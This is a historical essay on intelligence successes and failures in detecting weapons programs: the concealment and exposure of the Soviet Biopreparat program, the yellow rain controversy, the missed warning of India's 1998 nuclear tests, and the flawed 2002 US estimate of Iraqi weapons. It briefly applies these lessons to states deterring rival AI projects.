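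The Americans had encouraged this belief through an FBI and Army deception operation, which used a double agent to tell Moscow after November 1969 that the United States was still secretly making germ weapons. Soviet intelligence could never find the American sites because they did not exist. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the operation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

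Secrecy inside the Soviet Union probably did as much to hide the program as its buildings did. Biopreparat and its partners employed about 65 times as many people as South Africa's bomb program, so a leak should have been far more likely, yet no senior insider defected for sixteen years. Zilinskas says the program was classified more highly than the Soviet nuclear program because it was illegal. The KGB watched its scientists constantly, and only a handful could travel abroad. Most of them knew too little to describe the whole program.

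### Two defectors and the visits that followed

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a huge network that was engineering new strains of disease. Officials were cautious about his information at first because they knew so little about him, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001).

They soon believed him, and on 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published internal Soviet papers in which officials planned how to keep up the denials. Biopreparat's deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, took the written reply to the Foreign Ministry, where Deputy Minister Viktor Karpov told him that "none of what is written here is true".

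Much better intelligence did not stop the program. By Leitenberg's count, George Bush, Margaret Thatcher or their senior officials pressed the Soviet leaders about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Politburo papers show that Moscow had been preparing for scrutiny since November 1986, when talks on a chemical weapons treaty raised the prospect of foreign inspectors. The plan was to destroy the weapons stockpiles and keep the research, but the military put off the destruction for years.

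In January 1991 a British and American team visited Biopreparat sites for the first time. The Soviet hosts admitted nothing, and the team came home more suspicious than before. Alibekov defected to the United States in the autumn of 1992, became known as Ken Alibek and confirmed Pasechnik's account. In his book *Biohazard*, Alibek claims that the Soviets had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox.

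Some of Alibek's figures may be too high. The CIA and the US Defense Department concluded that he had exaggerated the amounts, but American visitors to Stepnogorsk later found ten fermenters, each four storeys high and holding 20,000 litres. Wampler and Blanton put the plant's capacity at 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days. The claim that the Soviets planned to deliver plague or smallpox on intercontinental missiles is more doubtful. Davis and Smithson both make this claim, but Leitenberg found no evidence of a germ warhead for such a missile, and the bombers he did find evidence for could not have reached the United States beyond Alaska. According to CISSM's slides, the missile claim is also missing from Alibek's debriefings. Defectors revealed what the West had missed, but they were not reliable on every detail.

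In September 1992 Russia signed a statement with Britain and the United States in which it admitted the violation and promised access to its Ministry of Defence sites. According to a 1999 British government answer in Parliament, officials visited four Russian facilities under the agreement, in October 1993 and January 1994. According to CISSM's slides, the visits confirmed what the British and American governments already believed. The officials did not visit the three main military laboratories, at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk.

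The agreement gave each side the right to visit the other, and Russian negotiators used it to demand access to American military medical laboratories overseas. They also insisted that both sides agree on lists of definitions before anyone could enter a Russian military site. David Franz, an American who took part, told the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011) that they argued in October 1994 over how many inspectors could come and what the hosts could cover up. He thought his own side had pushed too hard for confessions and brought too few scientists. The talks ended in 1996.

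The most revealing visit came in 1995, when newly independent Kazakhstan let an American team into Stepnogorsk. Kazakhstan had no secret of its own to protect there. The three Russian laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and he could not say whether offensive work continued in them.

### Yellow rain

The 1986 booklet also accused the Soviets of supplying toxins to their allies in Southeast Asia. Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, had first made this accusation in a speech in Berlin on 13 September 1981. The alleged weapons were mycotoxins, poisons that fungi produce (Tucker 2001, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*). The supposed victims were mainly Hmong villagers in Laos and Khmer Rouge fighters in Cambodia. Refugees described a yellow substance that fell from aircraft like rain, and American reports listed some 400 attacks. In February 1982 US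 intelligence agencies judged in a special NIE that Soviet-supplied toxins were the hypothesis that best fitted all the evidence, and that thousands of people had died.

Meselson was a sceptic here too. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) traces how each kind of evidence failed. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, examined a yellow sample under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. So were all the other samples that laboratories examined, at least 100 in total. American officials then suggested that the Soviets had added the pollen to help carry poison into the lungs. But the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots contained the same mixture.

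Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist, recognised the spots as bee droppings. In March 1984, he and Meselson observed wild honeybees near Chiang Mai, Thailand, showering an acre or more with droppings while flying too high to be easily seen.

The toxin findings came almost entirely from one laboratory at the University of Minnesota, which had worked with large amounts of the same poisons for years and could easily have contaminated its samples. The US Army's own laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no toxin, and British, Swedish and French government laboratories found none either. According to a 1987 report, the Minnesota laboratory had also reported toxins in 24 of 146 people whose samples served only for comparison, a false alarm rate of about one in six. Nearly 40 percent of the samples from alleged victims tested positive, but the victims had given blood and urine weeks after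 the supposed attacks, and in experiments on monkeys the toxin was detectable in blood for only about six hours.

The witness testimony also had problems. Interpreters for the first Army team picked only refugees who said they had seen an attack, and the questionnaire was worded as if one had happened. From 1983, a joint State and Defense Department team interviewed people again and checked their accounts against each other. One man who had said he saw a village gassed "with his own eyes" now said he had only heard about it. In November 1985, the team reported that the information on Laos was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. The government did not publish this finding or withdraw the charge.

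Katz and Singer (2022), who reviewed 8,529 pages of declassified documents, object that the bees can explain only the reports from Southeast Asia. The accusations also covered Afghanistan, where no such flights are known. The objection is fair, and Meselson's record on Sverdlovsk is a reason not to accept all his claims. But the objection doesn't make the laboratory results or the interviews more reliable, and CISSM's history of the Soviet program records no production of mycotoxins. At least in Southeast Asia, yellow rain looks like a false alarm.

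The yellow rain case also made the true accusation, about Sverdlovsk, harder to believe. Wampler and Blanton think that the collapse of the yellow rain case probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk, since both charges came from the same agencies. An outsider in the mid-1980s would have seen two accusations of treaty-breaking, each based heavily on secondhand testimony and denied by Moscow, and would have had no easy way to tell which was right.

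## India's nuclear tests of May 1998

On 11 May 1998 India announced that it had exploded three nuclear devices under the Thar Desert, and on 13 May it announced two more. Biopreparat had stayed hidden for sixteen years, but American agencies had known since India's first nuclear explosion in 1974 that it could build a bomb. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that took office in March 1998, had promised in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". But the agencies did not warn that the tests were about to happen. In Brookings' *The Lost Half Century* (2004), Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, recalls that the State Department and the White House learned of the first tests from CNN, and that he himself told the CIA's deputy director.

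### A known capability and a public promise

India's first test, on 18 May 1974, had also come as a surprise, although American agencies had anticipated China's first test ten years earlier. Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (2006), a guide to forty declassified documents, shows that analysts had even suggested in a 1965 estimate that India might call a test peaceful, as it did in 1974. In their own review, the agencies blamed the low priority they had given India and their failure to share information. According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*, each office had assumed that another was responsible for finding hard evidence of Indian intentions.

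India then went 24 years without testing, and American officials found reasons to expect this to continue. The CIA told Congress in 1997 that India could assemble a few weapons at short notice. But it thought India had probably put off a test in 1995 for fear of damaging its foreign relations and losing investment, according to the news story *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (1998). In a July 1996 email that Burr published, a US arms control official wrote that specialists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, believed Indian scientists knew their capability was inadequate and were not the ones pressing for a test. But that January, the State Department's intelligence bureau had listed India's nuclear establishment among those pressing for one. Burr thinks the Livermore view was influential and contributed to the surprise in 1998.

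The evidence about the politicians was better. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, the BJP leader, authorised preparations for a test during his less than two weeks as prime minister in 1996, but they stopped when his government fell. In August 1996 he asked the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, "What if we start underground tests?" The embassy concluded that he and his party would favour a test and that American arguments would not dissuade them.

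Vajpayee returned to power in March 1998. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a former ambassador to India, told ABC (1998) after the tests that Pakistan's prime minister had written to President Clinton on 3 April to say that India was going to test. On 13 April the CIA finished a paper on the new government's problems and prospects. It barely discussed nuclear weapons and suggested that a change of policy was not imminent.

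### The protest of December 1995

To test a bomb underground, engineers lower it down a shaft, run cables from it to measuring instruments and cover it with earth. American satellites photographed signs of such work at Pokhran, India's test site, in late 1995. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, cites this as an example of a chance discovery. Emails between officials who followed the pictures show how hard the images were to interpret. A cable seemed to change shape from one day to the next, perhaps only because the satellite had photographed it from a different angle, and one official described the evidence as "clear as mud".

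Washington protested anyway. The State Department issued an instruction on 10 December, and within a few days Wisner had shown a satellite photograph of the site to the principal secretary of Narasimha Rao, then prime minister, and warned that a test would "backfire". Clinton telephoned Rao, who said India would act "responsibly". The *New York Times* published the story on 15 December, and India did not test.

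Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the 1998 failure, said the Americans had probably averted an earlier test, according to a transcript released by the CIA (1998). But the documents leave room for doubt. Officials preparing to brief Congress in December 1995 did not believe that Rao had decided to test. In January 1996 a State Department analyst wrote that it would be "vintage Rao" to let the scientists prepare without authorising them to go ahead. Burr concludes that Rao did this. If so, the satellites had found real preparations for a test that might never have taken place, and the American protest had less effect than it seemed to.

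### How India hid the preparations

*Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) argues that Indian planners learned from the photograph which signs the Americans looked for. In 1998 crews at Pokhran worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking place by dawn. They hung camouflage netting over the shafts and covered the cables with sand and local plants. On the radio they used code words, such as "Taj Mahal" for one of the shafts. Scientists travelled in small groups under false names, supposedly to conferences, and wore army fatigues on the site to look like the soldiers who maintained it.

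Clark also says India created a diversion by making preparations for a minor anti-aircraft missile test, more than a thousand miles away, look like preparations for a ballistic missile test. He says American satellites turned to watch. His account relies partly on newspaper reports from the weeks after the tests. Jeremiah, who had seen the classified record, told reporters that he "wouldn't give too much credence" to the missile story.

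The political secrecy may have mattered as much as the camouflage. India's leaders did not tell even senior cabinet ministers about the decision to test. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for Congress, describes how the American ambassador to the United Nations raised the subject in New Delhi on 14 April. Indian leaders indicated that they would do nothing hasty and that a full review of security policy was under way. Moynihan thought that the people who promised the review did not know about the decision, and Jeremiah's team found some evidence that not all the leadership knew. If they were right, a cabinet minister spying for the United States could have sincerely reported that no test was coming.

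### Pictures that nobody acted on in time

The satellites did photograph the final preparations, including bulldozers near the site on 8 May, three days before the first tests, according to Rediff's *Why the CIA failed to detect plans for Pokhran* (1998), which summarised American press reports.

Accounts of the final hours before the tests differ. CBS News' *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?*, citing the *Washington Post*, says a satellite recorded clear evidence at midnight, six hours before the explosions, but analysts saw it only when they came to work on Monday. The *Post* report that Rediff summarised says an analyst noticed shortly after 3 a.m. that fences were coming down, but experienced officers took nearly five hours to arrive. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India is now a nuclear weapons state* says the only analyst assigned to the site noticed suspicious activity six hours before the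 tests and was still waiting for a review when India announced them.

On any of these accounts, the final pictures could have given Washington six hours' warning at most. The bulldozers could have given three days' warning, but they were much weaker evidence. Jeremiah pointed out that similar activity had gone on at Pokhran through most of the 1990s, so analysts had to judge whether the last few days were unusual.

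The United States had recently made the opposite mistake. In August 1997 satellites photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test on the Russian island of Novaya Zemlya, and the pictures were apparently more striking than those from Pokhran. After instruments detected a small seismic event on 16 August, the Clinton administration accused Russia of a probable test. *False Accusations, Undetected Tests and Implications for the CTB Treaty* (van der Vink, Park and colleagues, 1998) explains that the event was an earthquake more than 130 kilometres from the test site. The American analysts had used only the stations in their own monitoring system and left out one in northern Finland, whose data showed that the event was at least 80 kilometres from the site. The activity on the ground may have been for experiments with conventional explosives, which the test ban allows and which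 need almost the same preparations as a nuclear test.

### The Jeremiah review

George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, gave Jeremiah ten days to find out what had gone wrong. The report stayed classified, but Jeremiah described its findings at a news conference on 2 June. Asked how much of the surprise was an intelligence failure and how much was an Indian success, he said the two were "about equal."

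Jeremiah's main criticism was that intelligence officials and policymakers had assumed the BJP "would behave as we behave". They treated its manifesto as the sort of promise Western politicians drop once in office, and could not see why India would give up the economic benefits of restraint. He thought the party was entirely serious. Its previous government had lasted 13 days and the new one depended on a coalition of 14 parties, so it had reason to move quickly.

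He also found that American human intelligence was "seriously limited" worldwide. According to press reports summarised by Rediff, the CIA had failed to recruit anyone who knew India's nuclear intentions, and India had recently expelled the agency's deputy station chief after he tried to recruit the head of Indian counterintelligence.

The agencies also collected far more pictures than they could examine. Jeremiah said that a great deal of material ended each day "on the cutting room floor". One analyst was regularly assigned to the Indian task. Jeremiah's team put ten analysts on it for about five days, and even they could only begin to piece together signs that something might be going on. He was therefore judging the agencies partly by what ten times as many analysts could do when they already knew the outcome.

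American intelligence was not alone in assuming that others think as we do. Jeremiah said that several other governments had not expected the tests either, and Best quotes a respected scholar who wrote after the election that the BJP was unlikely to go openly nuclear. The analysts could also point out that India had come close to testing several times in the 1990s and pulled back. But this was a poor guide to Vajpayee's government, because he had ordered test preparations the last time he held office. Economic costs had probably deterred Rao, and the analysts seem to have assumed they would deter Vajpayee too, though he had given them reason to think otherwise.

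Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts whenever a country went through a major change, such as the BJP's election, and having some analysts argue for the unpopular conclusion. He also wanted better coordination between the agencies and more people to read imagery. Tenet accepted all the recommendations, many of which were not new. A January 1975 memorandum on the lessons of the first Indian test had already called for giving proliferation a higher priority, attending to human intelligence and making sure that interpreters examined the imagery analysts requested. Richelson calls the two diagnoses "strikingly similar".

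### What the seismic network recorded

The explosions of 11 May were easy to detect. Van der Vink and colleagues report that 62 stations used by the prototype data centre for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty recorded a seismic event of magnitude 5.2 that was unmistakably an explosion. Yet Pike (1998), in *A Major Intelligence Failure*, complained that the US president's national security adviser still had no independent confirmation of the tests that afternoon.

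India's scientists claimed yields of 43, 12 and 0.2 kilotons for the three devices, or about 55 kilotons in total. The 43-kiloton device was supposed to be a hydrogen bomb. Seismologists calculated from experience at other test sites that a magnitude of 5.2 meant a yield of about 12 kilotons, with a plausible range of 5 to 25.

Yield estimates based on seismic magnitude are uncertain because magnitude also depends on how well the surrounding rock transmits the shock. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the published formulas differ by more than a factor of four, nearly as large as the gap between 12 and 55 kilotons. The Bharat Rakshak Monitor (2001), an Indian defence journal, objected that too few earlier explosions or earthquakes had occurred at Pokhran to calibrate the site.

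Comparing the 1998 explosion with the one in 1974 avoids some of this difficulty, because India set off both at Pokhran. Records from a Canadian seismic array suggest that the second was about twice as powerful. India originally announced 12 kilotons for 1974. Even if that figure was right, the tests of 11 May would have totalled about 24 kilotons, less than half of what India claimed. If the 1974 yield was nearer 5 kilotons, as the seismic evidence suggests, the total would have been about 10. The comparison assumes that the rock responded similarly both times, which nobody outside India could check.

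Experts still disagreed about India's claims. Suzanna van Noyland of the Verification Technology Information Centre in London told Physics Today that the readings appeared fairly consistent with them. In November 1998, *India May Test Again Because H-Bomb Failed, U.S. Believes* (Hibbs, 1998) reported that senior American intelligence analysts had concluded that the thermonuclear device failed. If so, the Livermore specialists' doubts about India's technical ability were justified, but they were wrong to treat those doubts as a reason for India not to test.

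The tests of 13 May left no seismic trace. India claimed yields of 0.2 to 0.6 kilotons for the two devices, 0.8 in total. A station at Nilore in Pakistan, 750 kilometres away, should have detected any well-buried explosion above about 0.01 kilotons, but it recorded nothing. India later said the explosions took place in a sand dune, which would have muffled them. Seismologists who allowed generously for such effects still put the largest explosion that Nilore could have missed at 0.1 kilotons, an eighth of the claimed total. Critics of the test ban treaty argued that India had shown how easily a country could cheat undetected. Most American seismologists concluded instead that India had probably exaggerated the explosions, if they took place. A dozen specialists told Science that the network should easily have detected blasts of the size claimed.

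### Whether a warning would have prevented the tests

When asked whether better intelligence could have averted the tests, Jeremiah said, "Personal opinion, no." But Pike thought adequate warning might have let the United States dissuade India, as it appeared to have done in 1995.

A memorandum from the 1995 episode supports Jeremiah's view. Robert Rochlin, a scientist at the US arms control agency, wrote on 11 December 1995 that if Rao had already decided to test, the United States did not have enough leverage to change his mind, and all the major powers would have to act together. By May 1998 Vajpayee had decided to test, even though American law already threatened sanctions, which Clinton imposed on 13 May.

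Sokolski (2018) reports a similar pattern in *The Nuclear Proliferation Challenge*. The project behind it brought together more than 50 officials, intelligence officers and academics to study eight cases. When governments failed to act effectively against a nuclear program, lack of timely intelligence was rarely the reason. They often had other priorities, and in India's case policymakers concluded, rightly or wrongly, that they had no strong means of pressure. Former officials helped write and check these histories, and they may remember their choices as more constrained than they were. However, the same view of India appears in the 1995 memorandum, which was written before there was a failure to explain.

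A few days' warning of India's tests would also have given Washington longer to try to prevent Pakistan's, which Pakistan announced on 28 and 30 May. In December 1995 the State Department had wanted China to urge restraint on Pakistan. Even with warning in 1998, Washington might well have failed to stop Pakistan as well as India.

### The cost of showing the photograph

A government that confronts another with intelligence reveals something about how it was collected. In 1995 the Indians learned from the ambassador's photograph and from the press what American analysts could see at Pokhran and what they took as signs of a test. Jeremiah thought the agencies "probably did suffer a little bit" as a result, but he defended the decision to confront India because intelligence is valuable only if a government uses it.

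The disclosure explains only part of the surprise. India could have worked out some of the method without it, since anyone can calculate when a satellite will pass overhead, as The Week (2018) points out. The cameras still recorded the bulldozers and fences, but the concealment made the preparations look routine, which was enough to avoid detection because so few people were reading the images.

A state that wanted to deter a rival's AI project would face the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring such projects with the threat of sabotage, which works only if the rival believes that others can see what it is doing. But the more convincing the proof, the more the rival learns about what to hide next time. Covert sabotage can also give away a source if the victim works out how the attacker knew where to strike.

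Clark advises being most suspicious of any source the opponent already understands. Jeremiah said that after revealing one set of signs, the agencies had to learn to look for others, and that they did not have to reveal everything they had. They had more than two years to learn to look for other signs at Pokhran, but according to Clark they apparently still relied mainly on satellite pictures in May 1998.

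## The 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. But Iraq had got rid of its stocks soon after the Gulf War of 1991 and had not restarted any of the three programs. The agencies had missed India's 1998 nuclear tests partly because they expected India to go on behaving as it had before. They made a similar assumption about Iraq, which led to a false alarm.

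### The surprise of 1991

In November 1990, with war over Kuwait approaching, the agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had found no formal, coordinated program. After the war they learned from defectors and other sources that Iraq had been trying several ways of enriching uranium at once. The presidential commission that investigated the 2002 error, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in 2005. Its *Case Study* of Iraq quotes an official admission that the nuclear program went "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization".

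The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had the bomb in the mid-1990s if Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait. That is only a few years before the date the agencies had estimated, so they misjudged the program's size more than its timing.

In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programs, defected, and Iraq then admitted much that it had been hiding. It declared 30,165 litres of biological agent, whereas the agencies had thought before the Gulf War that it might have made up to 1,000. It also admitted to more work on the nerve agent VX, and in 1998 American tests found traces of VX in a missile warhead that Iraq had denied filling with it. All of this work dated from before 1991, but analysts took it as evidence that Iraq was still hiding weapons.

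Even so, their estimates of the nuclear program stayed cautious for most of the decade. In October 1997 they judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to make the material for a bomb, but could not say whether the starting point "was in the past or future". UN inspections ended in 1998, and as late as December 2000 the agencies saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to rebuild the program.

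In *Proof of the Bomb*, the political scientist Cullen Nutt argues that after a major miss an agency judges urgently, meaning that it collects more intelligence, takes far-fetched possibilities seriously and accepts weaker proof. After a major false alarm, he argues, it judges sceptically. He measures urgency by comparing two services that had similar information about the same country. *Article Review 119* (Bakich, 2019) summarises and criticises the book.

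Nutt's cases are Libya and Syria. Israeli intelligence did not know that Libya had a nuclear program until Libya agreed to give it up in December 2003, while the Americans, shaken by their failure to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, had pursued the evidence hard. The roles reversed over Syria. Israel, having missed Libya's program, was quick to suspect a reactor. The Americans, after their mistake over Iraq, held back until Israel gave them photographs from inside the building in 2007, and even then had only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons program. Although it happened only once, this reversal is good evidence for Nutt's theory, because a lasting difference in skill or temperament between the services could not explain it.

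Iraq in 2002 also seems to fit the theory. The National Intelligence Council, which oversees NIEs, later explained that analysts had feared "they may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991". Bakich objects that the attacks of 2001 were a failure about terrorism, so the theory implies the agencies should also have been quick to believe that Saddam had ties to al-Qaeda, but they stayed sceptical. Perhaps different groups of analysts learned different lessons, and those who worked on Iraqi weapons remembered 1991.

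### The October 2002 estimate

In September 2002, while Congress was debating military action, members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq's weapons. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's 2004 report, U.S. intelligence agencies had never produced an NIE devoted to the subject. An NIE normally takes months, but the agencies wrote this one in about three weeks.

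After the invasion, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group to search for the weapons. Duelfer, who led the group in its final months, writes in *Finding the Truth* that it worked from May 2003 to September 2004. The table compares the group's findings with the estimate's main judgments, as given in CIA's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002).

| Subject | October 2002 estimate | Iraq Survey Group |
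|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Iraq has them (high confidence), probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500, and has resumed production | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991, with no credible sign of production since |
| Biological weapons | Iraq has them (high confidence), and most parts of the program are larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War | Iraq destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992, and there is no evidence of the mobile factories the agencies described |
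| Nuclear weapons | Most agencies: Iraq is rebuilding its program and is likely to have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 (moderate confidence) | Iraq did not try to rebuild after 1991, and its ability to do so decayed |
| Missiles | Ranges exceed the UN limit of 150 kilometres (high confidence) | Correct |

The agencies were closer to the truth about Saddam's intentions. The British Iraq Inquiry quotes the Survey Group's finding that he wanted to recreate his weapons once sanctions ended. RFE/RL reports Duelfer's caveat that his team found no formal written strategy for doing so.

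The judgment about chemical weapons shows how the estimate became so confident on so little evidence. In spring 2002, satellites photographed a distinctive kind of tanker truck at Iraqi ammunition depots. Iraq had used such trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were moving chemical weapons again, that so many shipments meant the weapons had reached the army, and that Iraq must therefore have made more of them in the past year. Each inference depended on the one before. If, for illustration, each was 70 percent likely given the last, the conclusion was only about 34 percent likely. The analysts didn't account for uncertainty accumulating in this way.

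Analysts also misunderstood the images of Iraq's suspected weapons sites. They did not know that imagery collection against these sites had more than doubled from 2001 to 2002, so some of the apparent increase in activity may have come only from having more images. A review after the war concluded that the trucks in the images were probably doing ordinary maintenance and supply work.

In the classified text, analysts admitted to having "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile, and the head of Air Force intelligence dissented from the view that Iraq's small drones were meant mainly for germ warfare. The public version, CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), included fewer doubts. Where the classified text says "we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts", the public one says "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts". Officials had begun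 the public paper at the White House's request, months before the classified one, and phrases such as "we assess" disappeared from it when they tried to make the two match.

### The aluminum tubes

The nuclear judgment depended mainly on Iraq's attempt to buy tubes of a strong aluminum alloy. The agencies learned of the attempt in March 2001 and obtained samples from a shipment seized abroad. The CIA thought the tubes were rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders inside the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Iraq said they were bodies for 81-millimetre rockets.

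The agencies could have worked out what the tubes were for. The CIA relied on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, who thought it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq already had. The tubes matched that rocket exactly, including in alloy and wall thickness. Iraq had declared its use of the alloy to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1996, and the US Department of Energy had circulated the dimensions within the government in August 2001. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

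The Department of Energy's specialists, who knew centrifuges best, thought the tubes were too narrow for the job and their walls too thick. Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that centrifuges made from them could enrich uranium, but inefficiently. Iraq's best design from before 1991 could do four to five times as much enrichment work per machine. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges built from these tubes to make one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, far more than any country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run. Such a large order made more sense for rockets, which an army uses up.

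Tests did not settle the argument over the tubes. In January 2003 CIA contractors spun them and at first seemed to find them too weak for centrifuges. After the CIA questioned the method, the contractors sent a "correction" that showed the tubes surviving 90,000 revolutions a minute, but the Department of Energy did not accept it.

Every agency agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and the CIA kept telling policymakers so. But evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation, and Iraq would have wanted these tubes for its rockets whether or not it had a nuclear program. The CIA and the Army center also dismissed Iraq's account as a "cover story", though an innocent government would have given the same account.

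The best argument that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges was that it had demanded unusual precision. The Survey Group traced this demand partly to Iraqi engineers who feared being blamed for inaccurate rockets and tightened the specifications without finding the cause of the inaccuracy. This did not fully explain the demand, since just before the war Iraq was also accepting cruder tubes made at home. But the group found no centrifuge design that would have used the precise tubes.

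### The two dissents

The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the main nuclear judgment. It thought Saddam still wanted a bomb and was making at least a limited effort to maintain the skills and equipment for one. But it found too little evidence to conclude that Iraq had a coherent program, and it declined to predict when Iraq would have a bomb. It accepted the Energy Department's view of the tubes and added that Iraq had tried to buy them with unusually little secrecy.

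Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its program, citing attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the reassembly of former nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) would not have reached the same conclusion without the tubes. The phrase "most agencies" therefore included agencies that disagreed about whether the tubes were evidence. An Energy analyst later told the commission that nobody had pressed the department to agree, but that it hadn't wanted to "come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding.

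### Curveball

The judgment about biological weapons relied almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile factories. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the DIA's human intelligence service passed on almost 100 of his reports. The DIA service did not try to check his honesty, because it saw itself as a "conduit" and left that to the analysts. The analysts could tell that his story was technically plausible, but they could not meet him.

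The warnings accumulated slowly:

- In May 2000 an American official met Curveball to see whether he had been exposed to a germ agent. He had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign service had said he spoke none.
- In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that his mobile factories supposedly took. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites.
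- In April 2002 another foreign service wrote that some of his behaviour was "typical of individuals we would normally assess as fabricators", though it was still inclined to believe much of what he said.
- In the autumn of 2002 an official of the service handling him told a CIA division chief over lunch that he might be a fabricator and that meeting him would be a waste of time.

On 19 December 2002 CIA staff met to decide whether to trust Curveball. The officer who dealt with the foreign service argued that nobody had vetted him. The analyst responsible for Iraq's germ weapons replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source, and she prevailed. Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's story at the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The division chief says he warned the CIA's deputy director and its director, George Tenet, before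 the speech. Neither remembers being warned.

The agencies had believed that three other people supported Curveball's story. One recanted after the war. Another, supplied by an Iraqi exile group, had been labeled a fabricator in a DIA notice in May 2002, but the DIA never withdrew his report, and analysts used it again within two months. The third gave a single report. By January 2004 CIA investigators had travel records showing that Curveball was abroad when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a weapons plant in Iraq, and the CIA withdrew his reports that May. American troops had also found two trailers that the CIA announced were probably germ factories, but they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

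Curveball's lies about germ weapons also strengthened the judgment that Iraq had chemical weapons, though the two judgments looked independent. One chemical weapons analyst said that he and his colleagues had been moving towards the view that Iraq had only a small chemical program. They changed direction because they thought a country hiding germ weapons was probably hiding chemical weapons too.

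### Uranium from Niger

Between late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a refined form of uranium ore. The CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger to ask about it. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no such contract, though he had met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and suspected it wanted uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau called the claims about Africa "highly dubious", and only the Energy Department gave them much weight. According to the estimate, Iraq already had about 500 metric tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium, which inspectors checked once a year. New supplies would mainly have helped Iraq avoid those checks.

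On 9 October 2002, days after the estimate came out, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome papers that purported to record the deal. The State Department soon warned the other agencies that they might be fake. The CIA did not examine them for months, and nobody there asked to remove the claim about African uranium from President Bush's State of the Union address in January 2003. Bush attributed the claim to British intelligence. When IAEA staff received the papers, they saw at once that they were forgeries. One referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The Survey Group later found only one offer of uranium to Iraq since 1991, from a Ugandan businessman, and Iraq seems to have turned it down.

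The 2004 British review led by Lord Butler nevertheless called Britain's own claim about African uranium well-founded, because it was based on intelligence other than the forgeries. That finding supports only the claim that Iraq had sought uranium, and doesn't show that Iraq got any or had a program to use it.

### What the inspectors found

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Report, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004) states that their head, Hans Blix, reported in February 2003 that there was no evidence that Iraq still had the weapons or significant programs. The inspectors could not establish what had happened to some of Iraq's old chemical and biological stocks, as the Arms Control Association notes, so their reports did not clear Iraq. The nuclear findings were firmer. On 7 March, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head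 of the IAEA, told the Security Council that the Niger papers were not authentic and that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived program. They had also concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets.

Blix wanted some months to finish the inspections, but the invasion began on 20 March 2003. Four days earlier, Vice President Dick Cheney had said on television that ElBaradei was wrong.

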